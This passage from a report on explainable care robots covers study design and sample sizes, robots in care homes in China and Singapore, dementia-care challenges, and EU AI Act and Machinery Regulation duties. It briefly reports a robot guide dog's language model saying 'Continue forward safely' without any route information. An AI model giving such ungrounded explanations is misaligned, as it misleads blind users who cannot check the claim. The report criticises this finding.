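Many of these participants have little in common with the people who would live or work with the robots. In Ambsdorf and colleagues' experiment, 54 of the 92 were students, 66 were aged between 20 and 30, and 48 had a background related to computer science. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) reports a user study of a robot nursing assistant with 20 participants, 14 of them men, whose average age was 25. By contrast, 27 of the 31 staff were women on the ward where Gebellí and colleagues worked. The household survey of 33 people described earlier also drew on university volunteers.

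Computing students already know what a sensor is and expect software to fail, which probably matters more than age or sex itself. "Please wipe the scanner" might be enough for them, but a night-shift assistant might not know which part is the scanner or whether they are allowed to touch it. A test on students would then overestimate how well the sentence works. It could also underestimate the value of a fuller explanation, because students can guess what the short request leaves out.

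The test setting is another limitation. According to *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, researchers commonly test a single aspect of an interaction online. Ambsdorf and colleagues cite work in which video studies gave results broadly comparable to live ones, so online testing is often reasonable. But they also cite evidence that people are more willing to cooperate with a robot that is in the room. This could be decisive for fault recovery, because getting up to move a chair takes more willingness than ticking "move the chair" on a screen.

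In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use large language models. The review covers much more than explanation, including robots that tell stories or give language practice. No equally detailed count exists for explanation alone.

| Method | Studies (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 70 |
| Laboratory experiment | 58 |
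| Technical evaluation | 52 |
| Interviews | 29 |
| Field deployment | 17 |

The categories overlap, and four studies had both a laboratory experiment and a field deployment. Of the 12 studies on health care and wellbeing, four took place in the field. The robot was fully autonomous in only 46 of the 86 studies. In the others, a person controlled it or stepped in at some point, for example to approve what it was about to say. This protects participants but also prevents some of the mistakes that a deployed robot would make and have to explain.

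### How many people a test needs

Most effects of explanation are likely to be smaller than the 1.6 standard deviations in the office experiment. Suppose an explanation raises scores on a test of understanding by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be 6 points if the standard deviation is 20. An experimenter wants 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such experiments would detect it at the usual 5% significance level. With one group that hears the explanation and another that doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

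$n = \dfrac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For $d = 0.3$ this gives

$n = \dfrac{2 \times 7.84}{0.09} \approx 175$

or 350 people in all. The table compares this with the group sizes in some of the experiments.

| People per group | Smallest effect with 80% power | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 |
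|---|---|---|
| 14 (Das and colleagues) | 1.1 | 12% |
| 30 (Ambsdorf and colleagues) | 0.7 | 21% |
| 175 | 0.3 | 80% |

Null results from small groups therefore say little about modest effects. If explanations had made Ambsdorf and colleagues' robot seem more competent by 0.3 standard deviations, comparing two groups of 30 would have missed it about four times out of five. (They also compared two robots that the same people had watched, which helps somewhat.)

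Positive results from small groups tend to overstate the effect. With 14 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations in the sample. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, every experiment of this size that detects it will estimate it at more than two and a half times its true size. When journals and conferences prefer significant results, the published effects will be too large on average.

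Experimenters can manage with fewer people by testing everyone both with and without explanations. Each person then serves as their own comparison, and the number needed in total is

$n = \dfrac{2\,(1 - \rho)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two scores. If $\rho$ is 0.5, about 90 people are enough instead of 350. Das and colleagues gained something similar by measuring each person's improvement on a baseline. But explanations are awkward to test in this way because people can't unlearn them. A carer who has once heard about the smeared scanner will wipe it the next time, whether or not the robot says anything. The experimenter has to use different failures in the two halves and vary the order, and even then some general knowledge of the robot will carry over.

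### A test adequate for deployment

A hospital deciding whether to buy the delivery robot would need a test that uses failures the robot actually has. Staged failures each have one known cause, and in Das and colleagues' experiments the causes all came from a fixed list of six. Experimenters should instead draw failures from the robot's own records in similar buildings, including those it explained wrongly or didn't notice. An engineer should establish the cause of each failure by replaying the episode or changing the suspected cause, so that the test measures whether the explanation is faithful as well as how the listener reacts.

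The test should also last for weeks. In the *RFM-HRI* study, participants grew less confused over successive trials but more frustrated. Staff who welcome an explanation at first may find it irritating after a few days, and they may stop listening and miss something new. A longer test would also show whether people learn to prevent a failure, for example by wiping the scanner each morning, which may be more useful than any single repair.

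The participants should be the people who will use the robot, drawn from all shifts and including temporary staff and people with poor hearing or limited command of the language. If patients will also hear the explanations, the test must include them. Experimenters should record what people do: how long the robot stands idle, how often staff get it moving without calling an engineer, and how often they try the wrong remedy. They should also record whether people rightly let it carry on. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) uses such a decision. Participants read the robot's estimate of its chances at a task, along with its record and past failures on a similar task, and consider whether they would let it try in their home.

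Finally, some wards should have the same robot without explanations. Gebellí and colleagues came close to this kind of test, with a real robot, its intended users, real failures and five weeks of use. But every ward member had the "explain me more" button, so their study can't show what the explanations contributed. It would also be useful to test a third version that speaks as often as the explaining robot but gives no reasons, saying only "I have stopped", for example. Ambsdorf and colleagues thought their explaining robot seemed livelier simply because it communicated more, and this version would separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the talking.

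Such a test would be expensive. Colleagues on a ward teach one another, so whole wards have to receive one version or another, and people on the same ward count for less than the same number of strangers. If a ward has 20 staff and 5% of the variation in scores lies between wards, the number of people needed rises by a factor of

$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.05 = 1.95$

For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, that means about 340 people, or 17 wards, for each version of the robot. Switching each ward from one version to another halfway through would reduce these numbers, but staff who started with the explaining robot would remember what it had told them.

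## Robots in care homes, private homes and other workplaces

Robots are already at work in care homes, where the people around them do most of the explaining.

### Care robots in use in 2026

A four-storey centre for older people opened in March 2026 in Ronghua, a subdistrict in the south of Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’*, it has since used 43 different robots. One stir-fries vegetables, another carries trays to the tables, three give massages, and exoskeleton suits help people walk. Officials said about 10 of the 43 had been withdrawn for changes based on users' comments.

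Neither that article nor Dawn's *China launches world's first robotics elderly care* (2026) mentions a robot there that explains its own actions. Staff answer questions instead. One therapist can supervise three or four robots at a time, and the company that supplies the exoskeletons keeps a therapist on site to show people how to put them on. The centre also has suggestion boxes. It removed its most talkative robot, a life-size humanoid modelled on the Song-dynasty poet Su Dongpo, after a few days because almost nobody used it. The robot cost over 600,000 yuan and could recite verse and explain how to cook pork.

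In Singapore, a six-month study with about 70 older people in four care centres began in February 2026. The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* describes Lovot, one of the study's two robots, as a knee-high machine on wheels that recognises faces and reacts to people's expressions and tone of voice. Lovot makes baby-like noises but can't speak, so staff have to provide any explanation. Staff also do all the supervision and make all the decisions. The study should have ended around August, but the organisers do not seem to have published results.

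Temasek Foundation's *First-of-its-kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being across generations* summarises results from a different Singapore study of Lovot. The 12-week study included 105 older people, slightly more than half of whom had dementia. Participants reported better quality of life and greater happiness, and caregivers said they needed to prompt and supervise people less. The announcement mentions no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention. Still, people in care centres can apparently welcome a robot that never gives reasons for what it does.

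Shenzhen Nursing Home has used robots since 2019. Global Times describes robots there that recite poems, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess. A small robot called Wukong listens to residents' stories and briefly summarises their feelings, but these summaries don't explain the robot's own behaviour. The robot most likely to need to explain itself is a wheeled humanoid that delivers things, folds clothes and tidies tabletops while chatting with residents. If it put a resident's glasses in a drawer, the resident would want to know why. The article doesn't report whether the robot could answer, or who would answer if it couldn't.

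A care home in Hangzhou added three more robots in August 2026: a robotic wheelchair, an inspection robot and a companion robot (CRI, *Hangzhou*, 2026). Nearly all the robots at these sites do one narrow job or keep people company. None of the reports describes a robot that makes decisions about a resident's health, as the robot in the Cardiff scenario does.

### The dentures scenario, step by step

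The Cardiff robot notices that a person's speech has changed, works out why, asks whether the person wants their dentures, explains why they need them, and gives the caregiver a fuller explanation. By late 2026 there was some evidence for each step, but from different machines.

*Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reviews attempts to detect disorientation, or confusion about time, place or people. One program learned an older person's usual movements from GPS data and detected about 95% of cases, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Another used wearable motion sensors and scored 0.75 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Neither was a robot, and both tracked movement rather than speech. Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a care home, because if 40 residents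 each took one walk a day, staff would get about one false alarm daily.

UBTECH, a Chinese robot manufacturer, told Global Times that its companionship model recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. Recognising an emotion is different from noticing that a person sounds different from the day before. Akinrintoyo and Salomons also interviewed 14 family caregivers, professional caregivers and dementia practitioners, who rarely relied on a single sign and looked instead for patterns, such as repeated questions or waiting for a meal at the wrong time. A robot that spends months with somebody could record such patterns, but the researchers didn't test one in these interviews.

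**Inferring.** In this step, finding the dentures is much easier than ruling out a stroke. The assistive arm built by Besch and colleagues already uses a vision-language model to search for objects it has overlooked. But sudden slurred speech is a standard warning sign of a stroke, and a smile is not enough to dismiss it. The vision-language models in the FailBench test tended to call unclear robot attempts successful. A similar bias would be dangerous in a model judging whether a person looked well.

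Ten of the 14 interviewees wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in certain cases, including when safety was at risk or the situation was uncertain. Both were true here, so the robot should have called the caregiver as soon as it considered a stroke, and looked for the dentures afterwards.

*The use of a humanoid robot for older people with dementia* (2024) describes Adam, a humanoid that led activities in an aged care facility without a human facilitator. Some participants became confused, but Adam's encouraging words and the display on its screen helped them to continue. This suggests that a robot could ask about the dentures, but it may struggle to understand the reply because the person in the scenario only mumbles. A picture of the dentures on a screen might let the person point or nod instead.

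The evidence is also thinner for people with advanced dementia. *Let's make up a story*, a study of a storytelling robot in a memory care facility, excluded people with severe dementia because their ability to interact with the robot was limited.

The closest demonstration of a robot explaining its actions to the person it assists is a robot guide dog. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged Unitree robot led 12 people along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model described what the robot was doing in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". The Cardiff sentence, "You need your dentures to talk with your family", would exceed that limit by one word.

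Each person tried three versions twice. The first gave the language model only the obstacles the camera had detected. The second added the planned route. The third also included the route, but used a longer history of camera images and called the model every two seconds instead of every three. People generally rated the second version highest for satisfaction and trust. At an ordinary speaking rate, eight words take about three seconds, so the third version probably left people hardly any silence.

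The first version also shows how easily a language model can produce an unfaithful explanation. It had no information about the route, yet one of its messages was "Continue forward safely". A blind person following the robot couldn't tell that this was a guess. Young and colleagues measured only ratings, so the study doesn't show whether the better-liked explanations helped people understand the robot or walk more safely.

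Explaining to the caregiver is the step with the best support. The patrol robot that Gebellí and colleagues tested already reported to nursing staff by phone, though only about simple events, such as a closed door. A report on the dentures would also have to include the possible stroke.

No robot described here has carried out all five steps in sequence with a person who has dementia.

### Why explaining is hard in care

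A person with dementia may soon forget a robot's explanation. One family caregiver told Akinrintoyo and Salomons about relatives who looked at a clock designed for people with dementia and forgot the time straight afterwards. If a robot throws away a cracked cup at ten o'clock and explains why, the person might look for the cup at eleven and think somebody has stolen it. Even if the explanation was faithful, clear and well timed, the robot would need to repeat it. A robot that explains each surprising action only once, like the one Wang, Calandra and Klös designed, would be a poor fit for this person.

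The robot could repeat the reason whenever the person looks for the cup, without mentioning that it has said so before. It could also leave the information in the room. A professional caregiver explained that people without a clock don't know the time, but "If I put the clock in, they can work it out themselves". A note on the shelf where the cup stood might work the same way, at least for people in the earlier stages.

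Caregivers told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that some people also become angry or overwhelmed when someone contradicts their idea of where or when they are. The caregivers sometimes say nothing instead, and one admitted to not always telling the truth. This conflicts with the idea that a robot should give faithful explanations. Suppose a resident gets dressed at three in the morning to go to a job they left 20 years ago, and asks why the robot is in the way. Answering "You have dementia and you retired in 2006" could greatly distress them. One caregiver suggested that the robot could point out that it's dark outside and not yet time to get up. This is true, and it gives the resident a reason to go back to bed without an argument about the job.

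A robot can leave things out in this way without lying. Avoiding a lie is harder if the resident asks directly whether a dead husband is coming home. Caregivers disagree about such questions and decide partly from knowing the person, so a robot would do better to fetch one of them than to answer by its own policy. But one professional caregiver thought people accept corrections more easily from a computer than from caregivers, who irritate them by correcting them all the time. This is plausible, but the study interviewed only caregivers and practitioners, not people with dementia.

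Some people with dementia don't think of the robot as a machine. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on deception, describes a case where a member of staff introduced PARO, a robotic seal, as a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. In another, someone's mother asked, "Is this child a seal?", and another person greeted the robot as a little dog. In a third study, the staff and an experimenter treated a robot like a human baby. An explanation such as "My sensor detected your touch" would make little sense to a person who believes they are holding a baby.

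Lifelike robots could add to this confusion. UBTECH is selling a humanoid to single people and the over-60s, and CNA's *Chinese firm UBTech sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) reports that buyers can have it made to look like a loved one. If someone has forgotten that their wife is dead, a robot with her face would contradict any explanation that it was a machine. *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders* (Green, Dao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people, including 90 informal carers and 11 people with dementia. Both family and professional carers reported that humanoids could make people with dementia anxious, while all the groups liked robots that looked like animals. Participants also wanted a robot's sounds and abilities to match its appearance, so a robot seal that explained its navigation errors in speech might disturb people more than it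 helped them.

#### Hearing, speech and tone

A caregiver quoted in *Assessing the Acceptability of a Humanoid Robot for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) pointed out that older people often lose the ability to hear higher frequencies, process language more slowly and rely on reading lips. Most robots have no lips to read, but UBTECH says its humanoids keep speech and lip movements within 20 milliseconds of each other. A realistic face may therefore help such listeners, though it might also frighten them, and a screen showing the words in large print would be cheaper.

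A physical body may not help, either. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, 11 people with dementia and 11 caregivers tried Amazon's Alexa, a virtual robot and a physical one. About 80% agreed that Alexa could improve social interaction skills, compared with 65% for the physical robot. The average scores did not differ significantly, though with only 22 participants a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, a smart speaker might be a reasonable first choice for explaining medicine reminders.

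The tone of an explanation can affect trust even when its content stays the same. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, showed 140 older Americans illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant reminded a man to do something, or alerted him to an emergency, and then explained why. One group heard polite, considerate wording ("I thought a reminder now might be helpful"), and another heard the same facts worded bluntly ("take it out now"). Those who heard the polite version trusted the assistant more and were more willing to rely on it, but did not rate it as more intelligent. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the polite version would give the higher trust rating about two times in three.

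In emergencies, reasons based on what sensors had just detected were especially helpful, while reasons based on something the user had said earlier were less convincing. The participants were 66 years old on average, were mostly familiar with voice assistants, and rated scenes about someone else. The result still matters for care robots, because a manufacturer could make people rely more on a faulty robot just by making it more polite.

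#### Consent and privacy

A person with dementia who agrees to live with a robot may not remember agreeing. In *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, a study of a video-call robot, care staff wanted to assess residents' cognition before using the robot with them. This helps to identify who may benefit, but a resident's ability to decide can change from day to day. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* lists informed consent and confidentiality among the unresolved problems. A robot that explains what it is about to do, and stops if the person pulls away, at least gives them a chance to refuse each time.

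The Singapore study illustrates the privacy problem. Choo Poh Choo, an 80-year-old with dementia, liked talking to Lovot because she didn't have to worry about her words being passed on. Meanwhile, the organisers were collecting data through cameras built into the robots. The Straits Times doesn't report that anyone recorded her conversations, and she may have agreed to the filming. But she thought of the robot as a private listener, and Lovot can't speak, so it couldn't tell her about the cameras. Green and colleagues found that people would accept cameras and stored personal preferences if these improved safety or personalised the robot. People can only judge whether they do if somebody tells them about the cameras.

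Explanations can also reveal private information. In the study by Mathur, Rahman and Desai, the assistant justified a reminder to take out the rubbish by saying that the kitchen motion sensor had detected activity that morning. Anyone within earshot would learn that sensors track Arthur around his home. If the reminder were about medicine, or a third trip to the toilet in one night, the explanation would also reveal something about his health.

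Several people may ask a robot about the same action. Mathur, Mynatt and Zubatiy (2024), in *Categorizing Sources of Information for Explanations in Conversational AI Systems*, study homes shared with family caregivers and argue that a single question may need several explanations drawn from different sources. When a robot brings an extra tablet, a nurse needs its name and dose, and the resident needs to know what it's for. The resident's daughter may have a right to know, depending on what he has agreed to, but a visiting neighbour does not. The Cardiff paper allows the robot to give its longer explanation to everyone in the scenario, including friends. A safer default would be for the robot to say "It's time for your tablet" aloud and send the rest of the explanation to the nurse's phone.

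#### Staff time

Reading or listening to explanations takes time. The robot that Gebellí and colleagues tested entered rooms about 219 times a day. If staff spent a minute on an explanation after 1% of those visits, they would spend about two minutes a day on explanations. At 10%, they would spend about 22 minutes, and might switch the robot off. Seven of the 14 people whom Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said that caregivers' tolerance strongly influences whether a system stays in use.

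Some robots do fit into the working day. The study of Adam reported that the sessions added no work for nurses. In *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, recreation officers brought out robotic pets three times a week without changing their routines. It helped that a single group of staff was in charge, with less turnover than among the nurses. Someone who already knows the robot can also explain it to residents, which is harder for a temporary nurse on a night shift.

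### Hospitals, homes, factories and roads

How much an explanation can achieve depends on who needs it and how long they have. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Setting | Who asks | Time to explain | What a misunderstanding could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | Residents, relatives, care staff | Minutes for most questions, none during a fall | Distress, a missed illness, an injury |
| Hospital | Clinical staff and patients | Seconds in an emergency, longer in rehabilitation | Late or wrong treatment |
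| Private home | Householders, children and visitors, with no trained staff | Usually minutes | Breakages, burns, a fall |
| Factory | Trained workers and technicians | Seconds beside a moving arm, longer once it has stopped | Injury, lost production |
| Public road | Passengers, and people outside who can't ask | A second or two | Serious injury or death |

Working conditions differ between healthcare facilities. For *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a 14-week design workshop with 22 people, including health workers, engineers and artists. The participants progressed from sketches through cardboard models to full-size prototypes for an emergency department, a long-term rehabilitation facility and a sleep clinic. The emergency department is fast and chaotic, while rehabilitation staff must attend to patients' emotional as well as medical needs. The same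 explanation of a late delivery could therefore be too long for the emergency department and too curt for the rehabilitation facility.

Bai and colleagues also note that robots can add to staff's workload if they don't fit the way staff work. In their example, a nurse who helps a patient shower also talks with them and checks their skin for changes. If a robot took over the washing, somebody would still have to check the skin. Even a perfect explanation of how the robot washed the patient might leave out a change in their skin.

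In private homes, there may be nobody to ask about the robot. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, in People's Daily, reports that a company in Wuhan planned to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households from the third quarter of 2026. The robot, SeeLight S1, makes beds, cooks, does the laundry and cleans the toilet. The company promised guidance and a way to send feedback, and received over 2,000 messages from interested people. One couple, both 75, wanted a robot to cook, clean, chat and remind them to take their medicine. They would have to rely on the company's helpline for the help that therapists gave in Beijing.

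The company advertises that the robot keeps working until it finishes, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. This is a strength if a child has moved the laundry basket as a joke, but if the householder moved it because those clothes mustn't go in the machine, the robot should stop and ask. People would need to know how the robot tells these cases apart.

Robots can be easier to explain in factories than in homes. Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, quoted in the same article, contrasts homes with industrial settings where workflows are fixed. Trained workers can learn beforehand what a robot does at each stage, and a technician can read its log after it stops. People will probably need more explanation where robots work outside safety fences and change tasks often.

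Vehicles on roads have hardly any time to explain themselves. In the time it takes to say eight words, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 44 metres, while a guide dog robot at a slow walk covers about three. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviews research in which pedestrians trusted driverless cars more at crossings with traffic lights, because they expected the cars to obey the law. A familiar rule can thus replace an explanation when there is no time to give one. The paper also cites a study in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust after the car had clearly demonstrated its limits. Care homes could use both ideas by setting a fixed rule, such as "the robot never enters a bathroom unless someone calls it", and demonstrating what the robot does when it gets stuck.

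### Is explanation critical for deployment?

People use the robots at the centres in Beijing and Singapore every day, although the robots explain little or nothing. Setchi and colleagues called explainable robotics critical for successfully deploying many applications that involve people. These centres show that this claim is wrong if it means that robots can't enter care without explaining themselves.

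A defender of the claim could reply that these centres need plenty of explanation and get it from people. Someone has to show visitors how to wear an exoskeleton, and therapists watch the massage robots. On this view, a robot has to explain itself only when it works without staff nearby, as it may at any hour in a private home. Eight of the 14 people Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said disorientation was a particular problem at night, when few staff and no family are around.

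I find this reply largely convincing, but it makes the claim much narrower. It also makes the question partly about cost, since a centre can choose between a robot that explains itself and a therapist who explains several robots.

 The narrower claim would cover robots that work at night or in private homes.

The case for explainable robots rests partly on their users being unfamiliar with them. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 104 Koreans aged 65 and over, whose most common worries about such robots were that they would be difficult to use (41.3%), that they would touch their bodies (31.7%) and that fewer people would visit (29.8%). With 104 respondents, each figure could be off by about nine points, so the order is uncertain. Making a robot easier to use is also mostly a matter of instructions and simple controls. A robot that announced each touch might ease the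 worry about touch, but explanations would not prevent a loss of visits.

The other main argument for explanations is that they help people recover from a robot's errors. In the kitchen experiments by Das and colleagues, explanations helped people name the cause of a robot's failure, but the evidence that they chose better remedies was weaker. In Beijing, some of the useful explaining was done by users. An 80-year-old told the exoskeleton company that he needed help with stairs rather than flat ground, and its engineers sped up work on a stair-climbing mode. The poet robot was withdrawn because it met no need, but the reports don't give the reasons for most withdrawals, so they can't show how many better explanations would have prevented.

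Sceptics can point out that physical safety comes before explanation. CNA's January 2026 article *Singapore researchers develop world's first robotic chaperone to support seniors* describes a robot that holds people in a harness and catches them if they lose their balance. A fall takes about a second, so the robot has to act before it could explain anything. When the article appeared, the developers were waiting for regulatory approval and looking for ways to cover a price of about S$90,000, and neither obstacle had to do with explanation. In Beijing, a doctor set one woman's massage robot to its lowest intensity, which protects her whether or not she understands how the robot works.

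The 115 nursing home workers in the Korean surveys most wanted help with moving people, such as from a bed to a wheelchair, which involves close contact. A representative of the Beijing centre's supplier said that close-contact robots were the most requested but were not yet widely deployed because of safety concerns. This weakens the argument that a lack of explanations keeps robots out of care.

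Explanations can also make a robot physically safer, however. If a robot begins to lift someone's arm without warning, they may pull away, and a movement that was safe for a relaxed arm may hurt them. Saying "I'm going to lift your left arm now" could prevent this. But some residents won't hear the sentence, and others will forget it before the lift begins. The robot therefore has to be safe, with a grip that isn't too strong, even for someone who understands nothing it says.

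Injury records would be better evidence than these arguments. The articles on Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou mention no injuries, but they rely heavily on operators and suppliers, who have little reason to disclose any. The records would also need to state whether anyone nearby had time to act and whether they misunderstood the robot. The Wuhan company could collect some of this evidence in its home trial by recording what people ask the robot, when they stop it, and why any of them return it.

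## What laws and standards require robots to record and explain

EU law has detailed rules about manuals and records, but very little about explaining a robot's actions. All three are often called transparency, but a manufacturer can provide one and neglect the others. If a care robot reaches for a cup and its arm strikes a resident's wrist, investigators can use a recording to study the accident. The care home can learn from the manual beforehand what the robot can and can't do near people. But the resident who asks that afternoon why the robot moved needs an explanation of that particular movement.

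### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The Act divides them between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, an organisation that uses it, such as a care home.

*Article 13*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to give deployers complete, correct and clear instructions. These must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate, and which foreseeable uses could endanger people. A delivery robot's instructions should therefore explain how a dirty lens affects it. Deployers must also be able to interpret the system's output, a requirement that is awkward to apply when the output is an arm movement. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information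 that helps to explain its output. This seems to mean that a manufacturer has to describe an explanation function if the robot has one, but doesn't have to build one.

*Article 14* covers human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override it, and stop it in a safe state. A care robot that freezes halfway through lifting someone is not in a safe state. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this duty is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. Awareness may also fail to prevent over-reliance, since volunteers in the staged fire described earlier followed the robot even after hearing that it was broken.

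*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system after its sale. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a robot's manufacturer has to work out which events to log. *Article 26* requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately and to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the log may be gone if a family first asks about a fall eight months later.

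*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation only when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a public authority cuts a resident's care benefits because an AI system, using a robot's records of her daily life, has rated her as independent. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use, so she could probably demand an explanation from the authority. She probably couldn't demand one for the blow to her wrist, because an arm movement is hardly a decision by the care home.

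*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This reading comes close to requiring faithful explanations, since there is little point in challenging a reason that played no part in the decision, but Article 86 doesn't state that requirement explicitly. The July amendments don't postpone Article 86's original start date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

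### Which care robots the AI Act reaches

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's dates and scope in July 2026. A care robot's software can still become high-risk in two ways.

The first is through Annex III, which includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices. The European Commission counts a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood, but not a system that detects drowsy drivers, because fatigue and pain are physical states. Merely observing that someone is smiling doesn't count either. By this reasoning, the robot that ended a memory exercise because of a frustration score of 0.8 would be covered if it inferred the frustration from the user's face. The dentures robot is harder to place because it observed a smile and considered tiredness, neither of which is emotion recognition, but also considered stress.

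The second way is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if an outside body must assess a regulated product before sale and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. Under the July amendments, software that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that chooses a resident's music is therefore excluded. A learned policy that moves an arm near people is probably a safety component even if the manufacturer advertises it as a convenience, but it is high-risk only if the product also requires outside assessment. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to settle borderline cases early because the classification affects both market access and liability.

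How much of the AI Act applies depends on the product. Medical devices remain subject to the full Act. A rehabilitation exoskeleton is likely to count as one, as is the dentures robot if its manufacturer intends it to detect illness. Medical device law separately requires instructions for use and reports of serious incidents, but not an explanation of each movement. Most other care robots count as machinery, which the July amendments exempted from most of the Act.

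| Care robot sold in the EU | Where the duties on information, oversight and logs come from | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Companion that infers emotions from faces or voices | AI Act, for the emotion-recognition system | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | AI Act, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Other robot with high-risk AI | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
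| Robot without high-risk AI | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |

These dates will not apply to every robot on sale. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the AI Act's date, it can keep selling new units without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Robot developers often retrain their policies, so this exemption will often depend on whether a retrained policy counts as a significant change.

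The Act also leaves a gap in private homes, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. A couple with a household robot would therefore have no duty to keep its logs, even though they have no staff who could explain what it did.

Two duties already apply to robots that talk to people or read their emotions. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 50, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and deployers have had to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. A care home could meet the second duty with a notice.

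### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act's articles on logging, information and oversight no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

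People disagree about how much this matters. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, says the protection was moved rather than dropped. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result a two-year limbo. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

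The forklift example is a good argument for logging, but the limbo is less specific to machinery than the article suggests. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the high-risk duties for medical devices also start on 2 August 2028. Machinery will fall behind only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, also expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes.

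The provisions that the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules include the articles on logging, information, oversight and the logs that providers keep, but not Article 26 or Article 86. A care home with a robot that is only machinery may therefore have no duty under these rules to keep the robot's logs. From December 2027, a companion robot's mood detector will be subject to the AI Act's full requirements, while the software that keeps the robot's arm away from a resident's wrist will come under machinery rules that the Commission may still be writing.

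The Machinery Regulation already contains some rules for machines with some autonomy and what it calls self-evolving behaviour. One of them, listed among its ergonomic principles, is the closest EU law comes to requiring robots to explain themselves. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machines to communicate their planned actions clearly to operators, including what they will do and why.

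This might have helped at the table, because a carer who heard "I'm reaching for the cup" could have moved the resident's hand. But the rule covers planned actions, so it doesn't require the robot to explain the blow afterwards. It also protects operators, meaning people who run, clean or maintain the machine, which includes a carer but may not include a resident sitting next to the robot. It is also unclear whether a policy that stopped learning before the robot was sold counts as self-evolving.

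The same regulation requires software that performs a safety function in such machines to allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Manufacturers must also ensure that uploaded versions of the safety software can be traced for five years. Both records are for national authorities to check whether the machine conforms to the rules, so these provisions give an injured resident no right to see them.

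### Rules outside the EU

The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the part of the July amendments that changes the Machinery Regulation applies there too, but the rest does not. Robots sold in Northern Ireland should therefore have to meet the new AI requirements for machinery once the Commission finishes them.

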